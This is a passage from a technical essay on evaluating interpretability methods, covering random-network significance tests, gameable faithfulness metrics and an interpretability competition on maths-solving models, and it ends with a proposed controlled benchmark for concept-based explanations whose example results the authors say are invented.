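This threatens premise 2, because the planted explanation may be only one of several correct ones. A method that reported the circuit with A alone would lose points if the answer key listed B alone, even though the key would be no better supported. The best solution is to ask a question with only one correct answer. *Dead Salmons* points out that a fully specified intervention on a given network has a unique effect, but that a component's large effect doesn't make it the only possible location of a mechanism. Benchmarks that score predicted effects of edits, or the properties a model's answers depend on, are therefore safer than benchmarks that score circuits. If the evaluator wants a circuit, the answer key should include every circuit that passes the same interventions.

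Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable as long as they use only interventions that have already been tested. Otherwise, an engineer might disable node A because the explanation named only A, and find that the network behaved as before.

### Comparing results with random networks

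The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In standard analyses, some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. Explanation methods can produce similar artefacts, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

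The proposed remedy turns the weight-randomisation check into a significance test. The evaluator applies the method to the trained network and records a score T, such as the accuracy of the explanation. The evaluator then repeats the whole analysis on B networks with the same design but random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where the count covers the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If 3 of 100 random networks do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

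The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT on any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers passed.

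A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word representations explained about 45% of the variation before any further processing, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so training improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

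A random network is also a useful baseline for successes on controlled tasks, because a method deserves little credit for finding a concept that it also finds in an untrained network. As with the simpler check, passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is correct, and it gives no reason to prefer A over B or B over A. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of an arbitrary one.

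### Scores that a method can optimise

A high score is weak evidence if the method computes nearly the same quantity as the test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that common scores depend only on the input, the explanation and the model's predictions. An explanation method has access to all three, so it can search for the explanation that scores best. The paper proves that occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change, achieves the best possible result on two metrics based on deletion.

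*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searches for explanations that do well on two popular scores. Sufficiency measures whether the model stays confident when it sees only the features the explanation selected. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when those features are removed.

If the user wants to know the effect of deletion, the search is a good way to find it. But the score isn't independent evidence that the explanation reveals anything beyond that effect.

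Developers can also improve the scores by changing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing any of the model's predictions on full texts or the explanations for them. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a full text, 60% confident on the selected words and 50% confident on the remaining words. Sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, where higher is better for both. If a developer makes the model recognise incomplete texts and output 100% for the selected words and 0% for the rest, the scores rise to 0.2 and 0.8.

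Controlled tasks make it harder to tune a method for a high score, because the method has no access to the planted answer, but they don't prevent it. When the reference is the measured effect of an edit, as in CEBaB, a method that could use the same edits would have no error. Once a benchmark is public, researchers can also keep adjusting a method until its score improves.

Pando includes a small example of such tuning. The AI agent that tried to improve the investigator developed its variants only on car-buying models without trained explanations. Its final version beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, by 1.4 on the other subjects and by 0.8 on models with false explanations. The differences are within the margin of error, but we would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from fitting the development set. Zhong and colleagues could make this comparison only because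 they had kept the other models out of the search.

### A test on competition models

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue that the tight control in benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB limits what we can learn from them about frontier models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, they propose a competition that uses language models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest in solving hard mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change.

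The organisers can check the predictions because they have turned each problem into a template. In one template, the task is to find a length in a triangle whose sides can vary.

A short program computes the answer for any suitable side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many variants of a problem as they like and record whether the model solves them. They count a model as not robust on a problem if it fails on most of the variants, and they leave out unclear cases.

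The plan includes 150 problems for development and 30 for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 development cases and 240 test cases. To limit tuning, the organisers keep the test problems secret, run entries on their own computers without internet access, and bar teams from training on extra labelled data for the kinds of change used in the final test. The competition's website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, dates the closing workshop to 11 December 2026.

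Two simple baselines show how hard the task is. On a model with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time. The probe's accuracy varied by 7.5 points and the classifier's by 10, so the probe's 8-point advantage over guessing is doubtful.

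The competition avoids much of the transfer problem because its models learned to solve real problems and nobody planted anything in them. But the mechanism is also unknown, so the organisers can tell whether a model fails on the variants but not why. A model could fail simply because new side lengths make the arithmetic harder. The rules also allow entrants to use any statistics of the model's outputs, so a team could win by measuring confidence, without explaining anything about how the model reasons. A good result would show that a method can predict when a model is unreliable, which is valuable, but Štefánik and colleagues would need to compare it with the best method that ignores the model's internals before crediting interpretability.

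### Judging explanations by the actions they support

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness rarely sufficient and want researchers to judge explanations by the actions they support. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and an explanation correctly states that the model would have accepted an applicant five years younger. The applicant can't act on this, but a regulator looking for age discrimination could. The value of the explanation therefore depends on who receives it and what they can change.

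They argue that most methods display information about a model without specifying what should happen next. A developer can change the training data, for example, while a doctor may only be able to overrule a prediction. In their survey, 38% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly cites a growing number of studies in which doctors, teachers and other users could not act on explanations.

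In their checklist for papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application and an evaluation in the intended setting. They exempt research that aims only to understand networks scientifically.

Controlled tasks still matter because faithfulness is on the checklist too, and Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment shows why success in practice can't replace faithfulness. General satisfaction proves little. In the survey, about three quarters of the respondents said that explanations had helped them at least moderately, although many did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

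Naming the action also helps an evaluator choose a controlled task. If doctors will correct a model's concepts, the task should test corrections, as the robot benchmark does. If engineers will remove a component, the task should include redundant components like A and B, because an explanation that identifies only one of them would lead to a failed repair.

In a personal retrospective, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), who co-wrote the position paper, recalls that everyone in computer vision agreed to treat progress on the ImageNet classification challenge as progress in the field, and wishes explainability had an equivalent. The position paper does not advocate a single universal benchmark for evaluations with people, because tasks and users differ too much between fields. Researchers would also tune their methods most heavily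 to a single shared challenge, and nobody yet knows which mechanisms it would need to contain for success on it to carry over to a hospital or a bank.

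## A design for a controlled benchmark of concept-based explanations

A benchmark for concept-based explanations requires knowing what each test network responds to and including cases where an unfaithful explanation would look right. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) came close in *ICON decomposition*, where they trained 90 networks on generated images and measured each concept's importance by varying it in the generator. But the concepts that merely correlated with important ones never appeared in the images, so no network could have used them. The labels also depended on a weighted sum of concepts, which excluded rules where one concept's effect depends on another.

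The design below is our proposal for covering those cases, and it borrows heavily from earlier benchmarks. Nobody has built it, and we made up the results in its examples.

### Scenes, rules and networks

A program draws each scene from six yes-or-no concepts. The table shows three rules for labeling a scene "yes" or "no" based on these concepts.

| Concept | If absent | Additive rule | AND rule | Exclusive-or rule |
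|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | square | 2 points | used | used |
| Stripes | solid | 1 point | used | used |
| Outline | no outline | 1 point | – | – |
| Dot in the corner | no dot | 1 point | – | – |
| Red | blue | – | – | – |
| Dark background | light background | – | – | – |

The additive rule labels a scene "yes" if it has at least three of the five points. The AND rule requires both a triangle and stripes, and the exclusive-or rule requires exactly one of the two. The design takes its known labelling rules and independent settings from *Measuring What Matters*, whose Sudoku task also uses an AND rule.

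Each concept has only two values so that an edit has a single meaning. With three colours, "not red" could mean blue or green, and the two might affect a network differently. Nicolson and colleagues found that a CAV for red also pointed away from blue and green, so it partly stood for the absence of the other colours.

The program chooses the object's position, size and brightness and the background's texture at random, independently of the label. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), which also uses images with known concepts and rules, acknowledges that its evaluation did not isolate possible shortcuts in the background. Its test images also changed with the size of the training set. In one class, the number of test images that followed the first of two rules rose from 33 to 62 out of 100. Differences in results between training sizes could therefore come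 partly from the change in test images. Our design uses the same test scenes for every network.

Red is the misleading concept, because no rule uses it but it can be correlated with triangle. The correlation is 0, 0.8 or 1, so red and triangle are both present or both absent in 50%, 90% or 100% of the training scenes. Nicolson and colleagues' Elements pictures also had three levels of association between red and triangle. In their review of concept explanations, Yeh and colleagues describe an imaginary network that responds only to an animal's colour, in a data set where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. TCAV could easily report that "cat" matters to this network. Our middle level has the same 90% overlap.

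The last setting is label noise, for which the program flips either none or 10% of the training labels. Three rules, three correlations and two noise levels make 18 conditions. Each condition has ten networks, each with its own training scenes and random starting weights, for a total of 180. Both *Measuring What Matters* and Kumar and Ahuja also averaged their results over ten random seeds. Since every explanation method is applied to the same 180 networks, researchers can compare two methods network by network, which removes the effect of differences between networks.

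The AND rule produces a "yes" for only a quarter of the scenes when triangles and stripes are independent. Adding more "yes" scenes to balance the labels would make triangles and stripes correlated, because these scenes all contain striped triangles. We would therefore leave the imbalance and report accuracy for each label separately.

### The network's response as the correct answer

Many benchmarks with generated data score explanations against the rule built into the data. Their central assumption, according to an online catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, is that a network that predicts accurately has learned the intended reasoning. *CENDRe* (2026), for example, which extracts concepts from networks that classify signals, notes that there is no direct ground truth for what such a network relies on, and openly assumes that the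 network relies on the patterns that distinguish the classes.

Toker and colleagues' results show why this is risky. They fine-tuned three language models on the same generated interviews with nurses and measured how much each model's prediction changed when they changed the nurse's gender. Under the equations that generated the data, the effect was 1.27 (the sum of the absolute changes across the output classes). The effect was 1.19 and 1.31 in two of the models, but only 0.74 in the third, T5. An explanation of T5 that reported 1.27 would match the equations but badly overstate the effect of gender on T5's predictions.

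Our design therefore takes each network's measured response as the correct answer, as Toker and colleagues do for text and Rane and colleagues do for images. The program draws every test scene in all 64 combinations of the six concepts and keeps position, size and the other random details the same. Unlike some of Toker and colleagues' edits, switching a concept here changes nothing else, because no concept in the scenes causes another. We write e_j(x) for the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of concept j in scene x, here the change in the network's probability of "yes" when the concept goes from absent to present. The average effect E_j is the mean of e_j(x) over the test scenes, with the 64 combinations weighted by how often they occurred in that network's training data.

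The benchmark should also test explanations on inputs that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence, because wrong predictions also have causes, and people often want an explanation because the prediction was wrong. The DFKI catalogue mentions a recommendation to test only on inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, which makes sense when the reference is the data rule.

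Edits that break a correlation can take a network outside its training distribution. At a correlation of 0.8, a training set of 20,000 scenes has about 1,000 blue triangles and 1,000 red squares, so an edited scene still resembles some of the training scenes. At a correlation of 1, the training set has neither, so the network may respond erratically to a blue triangle.

The network was trained on many red triangles and blue squares, however, so the effect of changing shape and colour together is reliable. For the six conditions with perfect correlation, we would compare this joint effect with the total importance that a method gives to the two concepts. We would separately report how the effect is divided between shape and colour in the network, and how much that division varies over the ten seeds. If it varies a lot, the training data can't support an explanation that credits only one of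 the two.

### Scoring an explanation

Suppose a network has learned the additive rule from data with 10% of the labels flipped, and its probabilities are exactly right, so it gives 0.9 when the rule's answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no. Changing a square to a triangle changes the rule's answer in 75% of scenes, so the average effect of "triangle" is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Stripes decide the answer in 25% of scenes, so their average effect is 0.20. Red has no effect. The table compares two explanation methods on these three concepts.

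| Concept | Measured effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Stripes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Red | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Method A is off by 0.05 on every concept. Method B is off by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50, an average of 0.30, and it ranks the unused concept first. An explanation that assigned zero to every concept would have an average error of 0.27, slightly lower than B's, so the results should always include the all-zero explanation for comparison.

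The average error doesn't show what kind of mistake a method makes. A method that reported 1.00, 0.50 and 0.20 would have the same error as B but would put the concepts in the right order. We would therefore also report the highest importance each method gives to an unused concept, meaning one whose edits barely change the output in any scene.

Some methods, such as TCAV, don't estimate effects. TCAV scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 for the three concepts would give an error of 0.52 despite ranking them correctly. For such methods, we would use a version of Toker and colleagues' order-faithfulness, the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the right order. Method A gets all three pairs right, while Method B gets only one because it puts red above both triangle and stripes. All six concepts make 15 pairs, but four of these are ties under the additive rule. Stripes, outline and dot all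 have an effect of 0.20, and red and dark background have none. The score leaves out these four pairs because any order between tied concepts would be arbitrary.

A TCAV score also needs converting before it can be ranked by importance, because 0.5 means no consistent direction and a score near 0 is as strong as one near 1. Rane and colleagues divide the score's distance from 0.5 by 0.5, which turns 0.95 into 0.9 and 0.60 into 0.2. They then divide each method's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This lets them compare proportions across methods, but they caution that the results for CAVs and probes still partly reflect differences in scale. Dividing by the sum also hides the overall size of the effects, so a method that gave scores of 0.006, 0.002 and 0 for the network above would get a perfect result.

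### Matching discovered concepts to known ones

Sparse autoencoders and similar methods produce concepts without names, so an evaluator first has to decide which of them, if any, stands for stripes. Automatic names aren't reliable enough for this. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) compared predicted importance with measured effects on pairs of simple visual features. For images that were either striped or solid, neither "striped" nor "solid" was significantly important. The top concepts were "bars" and "cube", which made sense because every picture in that experiment showed a rectangle.

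We would match concepts by their behaviour instead, in four steps:

1. Compute every discovered concept's value on a set of labelled matching scenes, in which all six known concepts are independent.
2. Measure the correlation between each discovered concept and each known one.
3. Choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, and fix it.
4. Measure the correlations again on new scenes, and score the importances only where the match still holds.

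The matching scenes need independent concepts because a feature that responds only to red would correlate at 0.8 with triangle in the middle condition, and an evaluator could mistake it for a triangle detector. The second set of scenes guards against chance matches. With 100 scenes, the correlation between a random feature and a known concept is typically within about 0.1 of zero, but the best of 1,000 random features would reach about 0.3. On new scenes, that feature's correlation would fall back toward zero.

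If a known concept has no match, we would set the method's importance for it to zero. The one-to-one assignment penalizes a method that splits "stripes" into two features, one for striped triangles and one for striped squares, because it keeps only the better match. We would therefore repeat the scoring after adding together the importances of all features that best match the same concept. Reporting how far the best match exceeds the second-best, as Alshami and colleagues do in their purity score for CBMs, also helps, because a small gap for "stripes" would be a sign that the one-to-one result may be misleading.

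### When the average effect is zero

Average effects fail completely under the exclusive-or rule. The table shows the output of a network that has learned this rule perfectly from noise-free labels.

| | Solid | Striped | Effect of adding stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Triangle | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding stripes changes the answer in every scene. But if half the scenes contain triangles, the changes in those scenes cancel the changes in the others, and the average effect of stripes is zero. The same is true of triangles. An explanation that assigned zero effect to all six concepts would therefore have no error, even though the network depends entirely on two of them. Rane and colleagues' reference has the same limitation, because it doesn't attribute the effects of interactions to any single concept.

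Changing the mix of scenes doesn't help. If 70% of them contained triangles, the average effect of stripes would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. This number reflects the mix of scenes more than the network, which would be the same in both cases.

The solution is to measure conditional effects, which are averages over scenes with a particular value of another concept:

$$E_{j \mid k=v} = \text{mean of } e_j(x) \text{ over scenes in which concept } k \text{ has value } v$$

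Here the effect of stripes is +1 given a square and −1 given a triangle. Under the AND rule, it is 0 given a square and +1 given a triangle, so the average of 0.5 matches neither case. The predictions for the 64 versions of each test scene are enough to calculate all of these effects.

Many methods give one number per concept, so they can't represent a conditional effect. We would compare their scores with each concept's average absolute effect, which is 1 for both stripes and triangle in this example. A method that explains individual scenes should meet the stricter standard of matching e_j(x) in each scene. We would report the two results separately so that a method doesn't get full credit for detecting that stripes matter when it can't identify the direction of their effect.

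### Controls

The first control adds fake concepts, which the program assigns to each scene by coin toss and the method rates along with the real ones. Their true effect is zero, as it was for 85 of the 100 concepts in Rane and colleagues' simulation. A second version of this control shuffles the method's importances among the concepts, following Kumar and Ahuja's random-concept check. If the shuffled explanation scores as well as the original, either the method's importances are uninformative or the score doesn't distinguish good importances from random ones.

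*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced tests with randomised weights and randomised labels, and our design includes ten networks with random weights and ten trained on random labels. Their measured effects will be small but not zero, because even an untrained network gives slightly different outputs for a triangle and a square. If a method reports 0.60 for "triangle" on such a network, the score reflects the pictures rather than how the network uses the concept.

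For the missing-concept control, the evaluator removes "stripes" from the list of concepts given to a method and reruns the method on the same networks. The scores of the other five concepts shouldn't change. A method that attributes the effect of stripes to another concept would be hard to trust on real data, where lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Ideally, a method would also indicate that something is missing. Rane and colleagues' method does this by reporting the share of a layer's variation that none of the listed concepts explains. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained.

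How much a missing concept should matter depends on the rule. Leaving out stripes reduces the completeness score from 1 to 0 under the exclusive-or rule, as in the earlier example. Under our additive rule without label noise, the score falls only to 0.75, because the remaining concepts determine the label in 75% of the scenes.

The last control is a pair of simple baselines. The first subtracts the average output for scenes without a concept from the average for scenes with it. For the network with effects of 0.60 for triangle, 0.20 for stripes and 0.00 for red, this gives the correct effects for triangle and stripes. But at a correlation of 0.8 it gives red an importance of 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, because most red shapes are triangles. The second baseline is a linear regression of the network's output on all six concept labels. With enough scenes it recovers all three effects, because it separates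 red from triangle using the 10% of scenes in which they differ.

The regression will be hard for new methods to beat under the additive rule. In Rane and colleagues' simulation, a classical regression measure was slightly more accurate than their own method at the network's output, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15, although it was much less accurate in the internal layers. The regression gives zero for every concept under the exclusive-or rule, and it can't separate triangle from red when their correlation is 1. A more complicated method has to show its advantage in those conditions.

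### Private tests and a profile of results

We would publish one generator for development and keep a second one private, to make it harder to tune a method to the test. The private generator would use other shapes, colours and textures, and different concepts would take the roles of triangle, stripes and red. Developers would submit code for the organisers to run. The code would receive the trained network and a separate set of labelled scenes, but no edited pairs. Toker and colleagues separate their data in the same way.

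Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the benchmark. The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing each private generator after a year and replacing it. They would also need to check that the new one is about as difficult, for instance by rerunning the baselines.

We would report a profile for each method instead of a single number. Suppose one method has an error of 0.05 under both the additive rule and the AND rule and 0.50 under exclusive-or, while another has an error of 0.20 under all three. Both average 0.20, but the first is the better choice for someone whose model probably adds up evidence, and the second is better for someone who suspects interactions. The profile would give the error and the ranking score for each rule and correlation, the highest importance given to an unused concept, the quality of the concept matches, the results of the controls,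 and the number of concepts in the explanation.

When Rane and colleagues raised the correlation from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to concepts with no true importance rose 8- to 12-fold. Averaging results over all correlations would hide how quickly a method gets worse as the correlation rises, which is what someone with correlated data most needs to know.

### Checking the benchmark against people and photographs

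Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that performance on automatic measures reflect performance in real-world settings. A benchmark of triangles and stripes needs evidence of this before anyone uses it to choose a method for a hospital. As a preliminary check, the organisers should split the test scenes in half and confirm that both halves produce nearly the same scores. Li and colleagues used 0.9 as the minimum for this kind of agreement.

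We would run a small study with people to compare four methods with very different errors on the benchmark. Each method would have its own group of participants, and all explanations would be shown as the same kind of bar chart, so that only the content differs. Participants would study the chart for one network, see a scene with the network's answer, and predict whether the answer would change if, say, the stripes disappeared. This is a variant of counterfactual simulation, one of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest. The answer would change in half of the questions, so someone who always said "no" would score 50%. A fifth group would see a placebo chart with the importances assigned to the wrong concepts.

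The study would have 150 participants, with thirty in each of five groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a study of this size would usually detect a difference of about 9 points between two groups. The organisers would publish the expected order of the four methods in advance. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so the predicted order would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The organisers could first test the questions on language models, as in ConSim, but the models shouldn't replace human participants in a study meant to check an automatic test.

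The study would use only networks trained on the additive and AND rules, because one bar per concept can't show an effect that reverses direction.

**Edited photographs.** The second check uses real images with artefacts that a program has inserted and can therefore remove exactly. Rane and colleagues provide a good example. They added a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer data set and trained one network on each version. At 90%, the artefact accounted for 7.0 percentage points of the network's accuracy. They then tested the network trained without the artefact on images where the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, although the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. Rane and colleagues' own method attributed less than 1% to it.

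We would measure each network's response to removing the artefact, score at least eight explanation methods against it, and compare their ranking with the ranking on generated scenes. With eight methods, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A true correlation of about that size would reach this threshold only about half the time, so more methods or a second set of photographs would help. CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews could provide a further check for methods that work on both images and text.

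Some methods, including TCAV, also need example pictures of each concept, and drawings may not be a good substitute for photographs. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) computes a concept's importance once with generated examples and once with real ones, and takes the absolute difference:

$$\Delta s_c = \left| s_c^{\text{gen}} - s_c^{\text{real}} \right|$$

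If "striped" has an importance of 0.8 with drawings and 0.3 with photographs, the difference is 0.5. Large differences would suggest that a method's results on our scenes depend on the drawn examples.

The organisers should say in advance which results would count against the benchmark. We would consider it discredited as a guide to real models if the rank correlation were near zero or negative on two different sets of edited photographs, however consistent its scores were. We would also consider it discredited if participants did as well with the placebo chart as with the best method's chart, provided there was other evidence that they could use an accurate chart. To check this, the study should include a sixth group of 30 participants who see a chart of the measured effects. If this group did no better than the placebo group, the problem would be the chart or the task, and we could draw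 no conclusion about the benchmark from the study.

### Cost and omissions

Nicolson and colleagues generate an Elements image in 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for an image from CLEVR, a data set of rendered 3D shapes. At the Elements speed, generating 2,000 test scenes in 64 versions each would take under nine minutes, and generating 20,000 training scenes for each of the 180 networks would take about four hours. At CLEVR's speed, the test scenes alone would take almost six days. If each small network trains in five minutes, training all 180 would take 15 hours on one graphics card.

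Running the explanation methods would probably take longer. Running eight methods on 180 networks would take 240 hours at ten minutes per run, although several machines could share the 1,440 runs. Paying 180 study participants $15 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost $900 before platform fees. The largest expense is likely to be the time of the people who write the generators, run the submissions and design the study.

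Six concepts are far fewer than most real models use, which may make the methods look better than they are. When Rane and colleagues increased the number of listed concepts from 5 to 100, the error of every baseline they tested rose to between 0.40 and 0.85 in the layer before the output. Extra coin-toss labels would easily lengthen the list, but they wouldn't make the network more complicated. Sparse autoencoders in particular are meant for models with thousands of features, so their results on small networks may be a poor guide to how well they work at that scale.

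Real concepts also have less clear boundaries than a concept like "triangle". Dermatologists, for example, can disagree about whether a lesion's border is irregular. The design leaves out graded concepts and concepts that cause others, as an illness causes symptoms. It also doesn't test whether an explanation finds the right circuit inside the network. CBMs would need their own version, because they replace the network instead of explaining it. Their developers could train them on the same scenes and use the same edits, but would also have to test how correcting a predicted concept changes the model's output.
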